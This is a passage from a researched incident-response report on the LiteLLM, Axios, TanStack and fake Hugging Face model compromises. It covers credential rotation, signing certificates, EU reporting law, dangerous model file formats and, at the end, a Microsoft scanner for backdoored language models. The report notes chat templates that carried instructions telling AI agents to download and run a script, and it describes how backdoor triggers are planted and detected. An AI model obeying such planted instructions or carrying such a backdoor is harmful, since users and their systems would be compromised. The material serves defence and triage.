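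BerriAI replaced the key on 23 October. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* for LiteLLM now advises users to trust a signature from the old key only on an image published before the 1.107.0 release. The attacker had controlled the pipeline that used the key, so any signature made with it after that point could have come from the company or the attacker, and users cannot tell which. If the attacker obtained the key, they could also sign a new malicious image and give it an old version number. Users therefore need evidence of the publication date from outside the image, such as a digest recorded before the attack.

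BerriAI says, based on its own investigation, that all versions before 1.107.0 are safe, and nothing published so far contradicts it. But the attacker gained control of the company's repositories on 10 October, 11 days before the malicious release, so signatures alone cannot show that images from those 11 days are safe. A very cautious team could go back to a release from before 10 October, though that would bring back any flaws fixed since.

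Since 15 November the company has signed releases without a stored key. Each run of the release process gets a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but it probably would not have stopped the October attack if the attacker had again used the official release process. Signature checks are better suited to an attack like the one in March, in which the tampered packages never passed through the company's pipeline.

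Comparing a package's contents with its official source gives stronger evidence. After March, BerriAI checked 20 earlier PyPI releases. It recorded each release's hash, searched the release for known traces of the malware and compared its contents with the source code on GitHub. The same comparison would have exposed 1.107.0, because the startup files were in the packages but not in the official source.

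### Rotating the credentials

A user who ran either tampered release had to replace every credential the malware could read, and the order of the work matters.

As with keyv, users should first disconnect the machine and copy the evidence. They should then stop the theft before changing passwords, since a new password typed into an infected machine may be stolen too. In October, BerriAI advised users not to begin with pip, because running it would restart the malware. It advised them instead to delete the malicious files directly, stop the background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. IT-Administrator also reports the company's warning that a machine might be unsafe even if none of the known files were found.

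The team then lists the credentials to replace. BerriAI's list in March covered API keys, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), Kubernetes tokens, and any secret in a configuration file or environment variable. In October the company told users to change every password and access key that the affected computer could reach, which may be a much longer list. If the computer held a token that opens a password vault, the list should also include everything that token could read there.

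Logs can contain credentials, which is easy to forget. Six days before the March attack, BerriAI dealt with a bug that could copy users' API keys into the proxy's logs in readable form. In October it reported that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, which a proxy might then have logged. For each credential, the list should also record what it gives access to, which programs depend on it and who can revoke it.

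Staff should first revoke credentials that can reveal or create others, such as cloud administrator keys and code repository owners' tokens. Tokens that can publish software come next, because an attacker can use them to reach the company's customers. Keys for cloud and AI services are also urgent, because the attacker tested them quickly in October. Passwords that open a single internal database can usually follow, unless the database is reachable from the internet or holds especially sensitive data. Staff should do all this from a computer that was never exposed.

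Rotating a key means revoking the old one as well as issuing a new one, because in many systems the old key keeps working until someone revokes it. The team can confirm the revocation by trying the old key. It also has to look for anything the attacker created while that key still worked. In October BerriAI found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in one of its internal systems, and changing everyone else's password would have left that account open. The last step is to search each service's records for unexplained uses of the stolen credential.

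### Why partial rotation fails

Both LiteLLM attacks followed a rotation that somebody had left unfinished.

Before March, Aqua Security, the company that makes Trivy, replaced its credentials in stages instead of all together, and the attacker still had a way in. Staged rotation is risky because credentials are often connected. Suppose an attacker has stolen two tokens, one of which can read a build system's secret store. If the company replaces the other token first and saves the new one in that store, the attacker can read it. Every later replacement can leak in the same way until the company revokes the token that can read the store. The consequences spread well beyond Aqua when the tampered Trivy took BerriAI's publishing token, which the attacker used to reach LiteLLM's users.

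The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises BerriAI's own analysis of the October attack, which began with an exposed key. On 27 May someone at BerriAI mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

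On 10 October, four and a half months later, the attacker used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. That token gave the attacker control of every repository, and they used it to run build jobs that stole two engineers' tokens. They then got past the two-person approval check by starting the malicious release with one engineer's token and approving it with the other's.

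On the day of the attack, BerriAI suspected a recently patched vulnerability rather than the master key. It corrected this two days later. If it had only installed the patch, the master key would still have worked.

PyPI recommends its Trusted Publishers system to shorten the list. The system gives a release process a token that expires quickly, so there is no long-lasting publishing token to revoke after a theft. LiteLLM adopted it after March. The system limits what a thief can do with an old token, but someone who controls the release process can still request a new one, as the October attacker in effect did.

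### Why "it ran" is enough

In both LiteLLM attacks, a user belongs in the "assume compromised" tier if the malicious code ran, or may have run, where it could reach credentials. Waiting for signs of follow-on activity, as CISA did after SolarWinds, would be a mistake, because they may never appear on the user's machine. The use of a stolen cloud key leaves traces in the cloud provider's records, but these help only if the user keeps the records and somebody reads them. A week without signs of misuse doesn't show that the user is safe, since data from March was still turning up in August, and the October malware could have received new instructions long after it was installed.

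The rule has exceptions. A throwaway test container with no credentials and no access to other systems needs only a rebuild. So does a machine whose firewall blocked all outgoing traffic, because the malware may have collected passwords but could not send them. BerriAI's October warning was about computers connected to the internet. For either exception, the team needs a record that supports it, not just a belief that the machine held nothing important.

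Small teams may not be able to do all this. A start-up with four engineers may have a hundred keys, no list of them and no one whose job is security, and changing the wrong key can take its product offline. Replacing keys on this scale is difficult even for a company that knows exactly what it has exposed. BerriAI had flagged a handful of keys in May and still missed the most important one. A team told to replace everything at once may well do it badly and then wrongly believe it is safe.

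The objection is a good reason to shorten the list, but it does not show that the stolen keys are safe. The tier applies to each machine, so a company with one affected build server has to replace only the passwords that server could reach. Some of those will be unused, and the team can delete them without replacing them. It can spend the first few hours on the few that give access to other systems or can be used to publish software. If a key has to stay in use for another day, the team can cut its permissions, set a spending limit and watch the account, while keeping the key on the list as compromised until someone revokes it.

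## OpenAI, 2026: a company that was both a victim and a supplier

BerriAI passed the attacker's code on to its users. OpenAI ran tampered libraries twice in the spring of 2026 and found no sign that it had passed malware on to its users. Both times, it still had to ask all users of its Mac apps to update, because the malware might have reached the key OpenAI uses to sign them.

### How the Axios attack reached a signing job

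Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send and receive data over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two tampered versions from its lead maintainer's account. The maintainer later explained how he had lost control of the account, and the security researcher known as Solar Designer (2026) copied his explanation to a public mailing list. Someone posing as a company's founder had invited him to a Slack workspace full of convincing profiles, and then to a video meeting where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "missing item" he installed was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere.

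According to his timeline, version 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 at about 01:00, and npm removed both at 03:15. Users were reporting the attack by about 01:00, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. SANS Institute's *What We Learned* (2026), an emergency briefing, advised teams to check automated builds that ran between 00:00 and 03:00, which left out the last 15 minutes of exposure.

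SANS estimated there may have been 600,000 installs. The security firm Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026). That figure presumably includes only computers Huntress could see.

One of the installs was at OpenAI, where an automated job that helped sign macOS apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two coding tools, Codex and Codex CLI. OpenAI blamed a mistake in the job's configuration, which identified one component by a movable tag instead of a fixed version and set no dependency cooldown. A one-day cooldown would have kept the tampered release out.

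### What a thief could do with a signing certificate

A developer signs a finished app with a secret key, much as BerriAI signed its Docker images. A certificate links that key to the developer's name, so a computer can check who signed the app before opening it. Malware signed with a stolen certificate will almost certainly get past a computer's protections, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI flags third-party data issue*.

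That is a little too strong for Macs, because Apple adds a check called notarization. The developer sends the app to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that lack this approval, but users can override the block.

A thief with only OpenAI's signing key could make a fake ChatGPT that carried OpenAI's name, but the victim would have to override a warning to open it. A thief who could also notarize apps in OpenAI's name might avoid the warning, provided Apple's scan missed the malware. The signing job had access to the material for both signing and notarizing. Neither would let a thief alter the apps people already had, so the thief would have to persuade someone to install a fake.

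### Probably not stolen, but treated as stolen

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, citing when the malware ran, how the certificate entered the job and the order of the job's steps. An automated job can receive its secrets partway through, so malware that runs during package installation may finish before the certificate arrives. This seems to be OpenAI's argument, but it has not published the timings, and it also relied on "other mitigating factors" that it did not name. The argument would be weaker if the trojan was still running when the certificate arrived, as a remote access trojan might well be.

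OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate and published new builds of its Mac apps. OpenAI's signing job belongs in the "assume compromised" tier because malicious code ran where it could access a valuable credential. There was a good argument that the theft had failed, but no proof, and if the argument was wrong, people who installed a fake OpenAI app would be harmed.

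OpenAI checked the software it had published and found no unauthorised changes, so its customers were strictly "not exposed" to the tampered Axios. Mac users still had to take the steps in the "patch and resume" tier, because their clean apps carried a signature that would soon stop working.

| Users | Instruction in April | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| People with OpenAI's Mac apps | Update by 8 May, inside the app or from OpenAI's website | The job that ran Axios could reach the certificate for these apps |
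| Users on Windows, Linux, iOS, Android or the web | Do nothing | The certificate was for macOS apps only |
| Anyone with an OpenAI password or API key | Do not change it | OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems |

The advice about passwords has the least published support. It is plausible, because a signing job has little need for customers' passwords, but OpenAI did not list everything else the job could reach or explain how it had ruled out wider access.

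### Whether to revoke the certificate at once

OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April and scheduled full revocation for 8 May. It called this a 30-day window, though it was 28 days. The deadline fell 38 days after the malware ran.

There was a reasonable case for revoking the certificate sooner. Apple has a procedure for developers who suspect that their certificate and key have been compromised. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Notarization Always Fails, Now Stuck at Max Certificates, Can't Delete*, a support engineer explains that revoking such a certificate stops existing products from running, so developers should do it only if the key is compromised. OpenAI had said it was treating its certificate as compromised.

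9to5Mac (2020) reported a case of sudden revocation in which an automated mistake by Apple disabled every app made by the developer Charlie Monroe. Users saw a message that called the apps malware and advised deleting them, and for several hours Monroe did not know whether he still had a business. Revoking OpenAI's certificate on 10 April could have had the same effect on a great many users. Because an app that will not open cannot update itself, they would have searched online for a new copy and might have downloaded a fake ChatGPT.

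OpenAI reduced the risk of waiting by blocking new notarizations with the old certificate. Macs would by default block any fake app signed after that. OpenAI also reviewed all earlier notarizations made with the certificate and found no unexpected ones. It promised to revoke the certificate early if it saw misuse, but it might have learned of a fake only when somebody reported it, because a thief can sign an app on their own computer without leaving any record at Apple or OpenAI. Ed Skoudis, the president of SANS, expected the Axios attackers to go quiet before using what they had stolen.

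On balance the delay looks right. Theft was unlikely, a thief would still have faced the notarization check, and most users could update with little trouble. If a signed fake app had appeared in April, waiting until May would have been very hard to defend.

The deadline still surprised some users. heise online's *Alleged malware* describes Macs displaying warnings that old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas contained malware and moving the apps to the trash, in some cases right after a restart. OpenAI had warned that old versions "may not be functional" and that macOS would block them, but not that macOS would label them malware. In another forum thread, *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a user who had tried every fix ChatGPT suggested wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were feuding. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

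These users had to download the app again, as AppleInsider (2026) explained, but they did not belong in the "reinstall" tier because nothing had infected their Macs. People who have just learned that one malware warning was a false alarm may also be more likely to override the next, though this effect is hard to measure.

### TanStack, three days after the deadline

On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An outside researcher found them after 20 minutes, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). The malware stole credentials and could insert itself into its victims' own packages and republish them. The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* adds that, according to British officials, the uploads came in two phases, on 29 April and 11 May, so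 a search limited to 11 May might miss the earlier ones.

This time the malware reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. It accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took "limited credential material" from them, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also held signing certificates. OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted code releases.

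| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | An automated signing job | Two employees' devices |
| Signing keys within reach | macOS | macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Evidence of theft | OpenAI judged theft of the certificate unlikely | OpenAI confirmed the theft of some credentials |
| Public notice | 10 April, ten days after the attack | 13 May, two days after the 11 May uploads |
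| Mac users | Update by 8 May | Update by 12 June |
| Other users | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Passwords and API keys | No change | No change |

OpenAI's instructions barely changed, although the evidence was worse. It re-signed its apps for every affected platform, but only Mac users had to act. OpenAI did not explain why, but the likely reason is that macOS would block copies with the old signature. Even the new version that users had installed in April would stop working in June.

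The case for another month's delay was also weaker. OpenAI had confirmed a theft but did not say whether the signing keys were among the stolen credentials. It again blocked new notarizations, reviewed the earlier ones and found no misuse, which is reasonable protection on a Mac. But notarization is Apple's system and does not protect Windows users, and OpenAI gave no date for revoking the Windows certificate. The company may well have had a sound plan for Windows, but customers could not tell from the notice.

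After the Axios attack, OpenAI sped up its rollout of security controls, including dependency cooldowns and software that checks where a package came from. The two devices compromised in the TanStack attack had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI believes would have stopped the download. After an incident, a company should probably secure its build systems first, because they hold the most valuable keys, but the TanStack attack shows that an ordinary laptop can give an attacker the same keys if they are stored in a code repository.

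Attackers briefly compromised one of the French AI company Mistral's code management systems on 12 May and contaminated some of its packages, a Mistral spokesperson told The Record. Anyone who installed those packages had to go through full triage, whereas OpenAI's customers only had to replace an app that had not been tampered with.

### What customers need from a notice

To work out which group they are in, customers need a supplier's notice to include the affected versions, the times, what the malicious code could reach, what the supplier has ruled out and how, and what it still does not know.

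OpenAI's April and May version lists are easy to confuse because they look almost identical and follow nearly the same sentence. The April list gave the earliest versions with the new certificate, such as ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051, so anyone with that version or a later one did not need to update. The May list gave the last versions with the old certificate, such as 1.2026.118, so anyone with that version had to update. A reader who assumed that both lists gave the versions to install would have chosen one that was about to stop working. "Install a version later than this one" would have made the May list clearer. AppleInsider gave a different version for May, 1.2026.125.

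The April notice dates the Axios attack to 31 March but does not give the hour when OpenAI's job ran the tampered version. The May notice gives neither the date of the TanStack attack nor the period when the malware was active on the two devices. These missing details would show a corporate customer looking for suspicious activity where in its logs to start, though most people with a Mac app would have no use for them.

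The April notice is fairly good on reach and evidence. It identifies the job, the tampered version and the certificate, and describes the checks on notarization and published software. The May notice is less detailed and does not name the TanStack package or identify the stolen credentials. Its main text lists signing certificates for three platforms, but the answers at the end add Android.

In both notices, OpenAI also answers "No" to the question of whether its products or user data were compromised, then explains that it "found no evidence" of this. Finding no evidence does not rule out a compromise, because logs can have gaps, as federal agencies' logs did in the SolarWinds case. A better notice would name the records that investigators searched and the period those records covered.

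Customers also need instructions that suit their role. OpenAI told individuals to avoid installers from emails, adverts and third-party sites, which matters when a thief may be able to sign fakes. It has a separate help page for administrators at companies that allow only approved apps on their Macs. Rules based on OpenAI's Team ID, which identifies its developer account, may need no change, but rules that check the certificate's fingerprint need the new fingerprint. Otherwise, an employee who updated as instructed could find the new app blocked.

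### What EU law now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They include a duty to inform users and cover products that were already on the market. OpenAI's two incidents happened before these duties applied, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that the reporting rules are not retroactive.

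A manufacturer must report a severe incident to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Under the act, an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The act gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. An exposed signing key would probably also count, since a thief could use it to get malware onto users' computers. OpenAI's view that theft was unlikely might support an argument against reporting, but relying on it would be risky because the act covers incidents "capable of leading" to malicious code running.

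The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, including about any steps they can take. The act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the response team may do so itself. A notice on a website can be enough, but the act's introductory text suggests contacting users directly when the manufacturer can and the risk justifies it. It is unclear whether a ten-day wait like the one in April would count as timely.

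Companies can comply with this duty and still leave customers unable to triage their systems. *Get Ready* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, stresses the steps users can take to reduce their risk. Under the act, the notice to users need not include an exposure window, a list of what the code could reach or the evidence for what the company has ruled out. The root cause and a detailed description of the incident go into the final report to the authorities.

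The duty to give notice also doesn't apply to everyone. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. The act covers software that users download, but generally not software that runs only on a company's servers. The ChatGPT app for Mac would therefore fall under the act, but the website on its own probably would not. Free open-source software is usually outside the rules for manufacturers unless somebody makes money from it in certain ways, so the volunteers behind a library may have no legal duty to warn anyone. A company that builds the library into its product must report once it confirms that the product is affected.

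Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The act's article on fines does not apply until December 2027, and even then, small companies will not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

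## The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, 2026: malicious code shipped with a model

On 7 May 2026, researchers at the AI security firm HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face. This was the day before the first deadline for OpenAI's Mac users to update their apps. The main danger for those users was that a thief might sign a fake app with a stolen key, but the fake model didn't need one.

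OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter in April. It finds and removes personal information in text, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake was called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake's publisher copied the real model's page almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, but changed the instructions so that users would copy the whole repository and run a script, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

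The loader printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model script while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows. The attacker could change that command without editing the repository. On Windows, the command downloaded more scripts and then a credential stealer, which collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts, saved logins for other servers, and screenshots.

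The fake was an imitation of OpenAI's model rather than a tampered release in the strict sense. The real model was unaltered, and people who used it were not exposed. A company that searches its systems for "privacy-filter" without the publisher's name will find users of both the real model and the fake, and will have to separate them.

### Sorting users by what they ran

Someone who only looked at the page is not exposed. Someone who downloaded the files but ran nothing belongs in the "patch and resume" tier and needs to delete every copy, including any in shared folders and backups, before downloading the real model. HiddenLayer's warning covers only people who ran a file, whereas with keyv, opening the folder in a code editor could start the malware. A Windows computer with the downloaded files belongs in the top tier unless records show that nobody ran them.

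Anyone who ran the scripts on Windows belongs in the "assume compromised" tier. This includes users who remember refusing one script's request for administrator rights and those who ran the scripts in a virtual machine. HiddenLayer exempts neither group. The stealer checked for signs of a virtual machine, so it may have stopped on some test systems, but neither a refused request nor a virtual machine is good evidence that the theft failed.

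On Linux and macOS the loader ran, but the step that called PowerShell failed without an error message. These users also fit the "patch and resume" tier, although malicious code ran on their computers. Changing the command on the text-sharing site would not have helped the attacker, because the loader would still have passed it to a Windows tool. A different loader might have worked, so the team should check that the hash of its copy matches one HiddenLayer published. If it doesn't, nobody has shown that the loader was harmless on that system.

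A connection to the text-sharing site in network logs does not prove that a computer was harmed. The loader contacted the site before it called PowerShell, so a Mac could show that connection and be unharmed, and other people use the site for ordinary purposes. A connection to the server that supplied the next script is much stronger evidence that the Windows attack went ahead, and a connection to the address that received the stolen data is stronger still.

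HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, anthfu, with names that suggested versions of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Their loader was nearly identical and fetched its command from the same page. The account uploaded them on 24 April, so a search that starts on 7 May would miss almost two weeks of possible infections.

### How the advice changed overnight

HiddenLayer published its first instructions on the afternoon of 7 May, and by early the next morning it had replaced them with stricter ones.

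| | First version, 7 May | Later version, 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Anyone who copied the repository and ran start.bat or loader.py on Windows | Anyone who ran any file from it, or from the six related repositories, on Windows |
| The computer | Disconnect it from sensitive networks, run a full antivirus scan and check for further compromise | Isolate it, and wipe and reinstall it rather than trying to clean it |
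| Logging in | No instruction | Do not log in to anything from the computer before wiping it |
| Credentials | Replace everything the computer could access, including SSH keys, cloud tokens, browser passwords and .env files in nearby project folders | Replace everything stored in browsers, password managers and credential stores, including session cookies, SSH keys, FTP logins and cloud tokens |
| Cryptocurrency | No instruction | Move funds to a new wallet created on a clean device |
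| Discord | No instruction | End all sessions and reset passwords |
| Company network | No instruction | Block the listed addresses and search old logs for connections to them |

The most important change was to wipe the computer instead of scanning it. The malware set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it, tried to disable other Windows monitoring, and later removed some of its own traces, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that the computer is safe.

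Wiping the computer is a reasonable precaution even though the stealer ran only once. In the copies HiddenLayer examined, the malware started through a scheduled task, then deleted the task, and had no means of restarting after a reboot. But one of the scripts had changed over time, and on 26 April the same server was distributing a different program, which contacted a control server known from an earlier attack. Someone who ran one of the six older repositories that week might have received something other than the stealer.

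The new warning about session cookies is also easy to overlook. A session cookie keeps a browser signed in, so a thief who copies it may get into an account without the password or the second login step. Users should therefore end existing sessions as well as change their passwords.

The later version omits a useful step from the first, which was to replace any secrets stored in .env files in nearby folders. These files hold a program's settings, and developers often keep secrets in them. HiddenLayer's analysis of the stealer does not mention .env files, but the attacker could change what the loader downloaded, so a cautious team would still replace those secrets.

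Punto Informatico's *Privacy Filter su Hugging Face, ma è la versione infetta* gave simpler but less safe advice, telling users to delete the repository and change all their passwords. Someone who never ran the scripts doesn't need to do all of this. A Windows user who ran them needs to do more, because these steps leave any malware on the computer.

### What 244,000 downloads measured

The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* counted these downloads as infections, reporting malware on "more than 240,000 computers". HiddenLayer thought the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three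 digits.

Even if no one had inflated it, the download count could not have measured the number of victims. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in a repository, by default a small settings file called config.json. It also counts HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file but not its contents. A program could therefore add thousands of downloads without ever receiving the malicious script. For datasets, the site merges requests made from the same internet address within five minutes, according to *Datasets Download Stats*, but *Models Download Stats* describes no such step.

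The count also includes people who never ran anything and people on Macs. Punto Informatico reported that nobody knew the exact number of victims. Stars and likes are just as easy to fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reported that in November 2026 attackers promoting fake game cheats traded some 340,000 stars among their own GitHub accounts.

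Hugging Face offers a company little help in finding out whether its staff downloaded the fake. The report described in Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which repositories or files. Hugging Face sells detailed request logs for a model only to its publisher, who in this case was the attacker.

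The company therefore has to rely on its own records. To find out who received the scripts, it can search computers, shared drives and model caches for files with the published hashes. Process logs may show whether anyone ran the scripts, and firewall or proxy logs may show whether the later stages followed. On Windows, one trace was a command window that stayed open and whose record included the name of the downloaded script, update.bat.

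### Which model files can run code

In the privacy-filter case people ran the script themselves. With some other malicious models, loading the file is enough.

The best-known example is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, and notes that pickle is the default for PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says attackers can similarly abuse Lambda layers, a feature of Keras, another AI library.

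Many publishers still use pickle, although safer formats exist. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Publishers add custom loader code when a model's design is too unusual for standard libraries to load. A user normally has to permit this code with the trust_remote_code setting, and it then runs with the same access as any other program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or under 2%. Refusing to run it would still rule out some legitimate models.

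| Part of the model | Can loading it run code? | What a scan can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Yes | It can find dangerous instructions, but a clean result may be wrong |
| Custom loader code | Yes, if the user permits it | It can find known malware, but the code needs the same review as any other program |
| GGUF file, a format for running models locally | Not normally, though the file can carry a hidden program and hidden instructions | It can find extra data after the weights or a suspicious template |
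| Safetensors file | No, because it holds only numbers and a description of them | It can confirm that the format is valid, which says nothing about the other files in the repository |

Pickle scanners flag some harmless models and miss some malicious ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. None of the three existing scanners they tested could read a group of malicious files packed in an unusual way. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but attackers have had little time to look for ways around it.

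Attackers have already found ways around PickleScan. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose pickle files broke off partway through. PickleScan reported an error but didn't flag the files as dangerous, although the malicious instructions came before the break and would have run before loading failed. The models apparently stayed on the site for more than eight months.

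Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on their collection and found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, because these tools mainly check model files. A repository could therefore pass such a scan and still contain a malicious loader.py.

GGUF is a data format, so loading a GGUF file should not run a program, but attackers have used the format to spread malware. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November and found five malicious ones. Two had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. The attacker later changed the chat template, a small script that prepares each conversation for the model, so that the model began its answers with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the trojan. The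 templates in the other three models contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data attached, so attackers can't hide malicious code that way. But safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so a team has to check the whole repository even when the weights are in the safest format.

### Tracing a model by revision and hash

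The fake Privacy Filter relied on people not noticing the publisher's name. Checking the name is a good habit, but users can still get the wrong model even when the name is correct.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how someone can replace a model on Hugging Face. A model's full name there consists of its publisher's name and its own. If the publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name and upload a different model under the same full name. Programs that still use that name then download the new model.

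Sometimes the model would be unavailable until the attacker replaced it, which would warn users. This outage doesn't happen if the publisher transferred the model to another account before the old one disappeared. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so they keep working until an attacker registers the old name. The redirection then stops, and users start receiving the attacker's model.

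Unit 42 found models on Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, that Google still listed as verified although their publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of those publishers' names, uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access, and got into the container where Vertex AI ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now checks daily for models whose publishers no longer exist, but Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. A company that gets its models through a cloud service might receive a malicious one without connecting to Hugging Face, so searching its network logs for that site would find nothing.

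Responders therefore need the exact revision, which identifies one saved state of a repository. Unit 42 advises developers to pin it and to keep their own copies of important models. If an attacker took over the repository's name, a request for the old revision should fail instead of silently fetching the replacement.

The response tier can also depend on which revision of the model a user downloaded. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that copies of the two trojan-carrying GGUF models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the template that got users to start it. A user with an early copy can probably delete it and carry on, but a user with a later copy has to find out whether anybody ran the command.

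Hashes help find copies under other names. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available under a different name on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The hash matched, and the page showed 173 downloads. Downloads of copies like this one are not included in the 2,428 Hugging Face downloads that Düzgün took as the maximum number of affected users.

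A matching hash proves that a team has the malicious file, but a file with a different hash may still be malicious, because changing a single character changes the hash. HiddenLayer had to publish separate hashes for the two nearly identical loaders. The best record is made at download and lists the source, the publisher, the revision and the hash of every file.

### The weights that came with the scripts

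A company can triage the privacy-filter case like any other malware case. The team looks for copies in different places because the program arrived with an AI model, but the response is otherwise almost the same.

HiddenLayer analysed the scripts and the stealer but not the weights, so the company still doesn't know how any weights from the repository behave. A team that kept a weights file from the fake can compare the file's hash with that of OpenAI's file. If the hashes match, the weights are OpenAI's. A mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as conversion to another format, but there is little reason to keep the file when the real one is available.

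If a suspect model has no trusted original, a team can't check it by comparing hashes, and even a safetensors file that passes every scan can contain a backdoor. For example, a backdoored privacy filter might leave personal details in any text that contains a certain phrase. To look for such a backdoor, the team has to test the model itself.

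## Microsoft's backdoor scanner, 2026: can a test clear a suspect model?

A company usually won't notice that its language model contains a backdoor. The model answers normally until the trigger appears, and even then the computer starts no extra process, creates no new file and contacts no unfamiliar address. The file searches and network logs that helped triage LiteLLM's users therefore can't help identify a backdoored model.

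A strange answer isn't strong evidence of a backdoor either. The effect of a backdoor can be hard to tell from the mistakes of a badly trained model, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in a model without comparing it to a trusted original. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything. The scanner measures activity inside the model, so it needs the model's files and can't check a model that a company reaches only through an online service.

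### How the scanner works

People usually insert a backdoor by training a model on examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise these poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner uses this memorisation in four steps.

First, the scanner gets the model to leak its training data. It gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker where the user's message would begin, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

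In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated text. It groups outputs that share fragments, keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It puts each candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts, p, and calculates a score:

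L(x) = average over p of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D]

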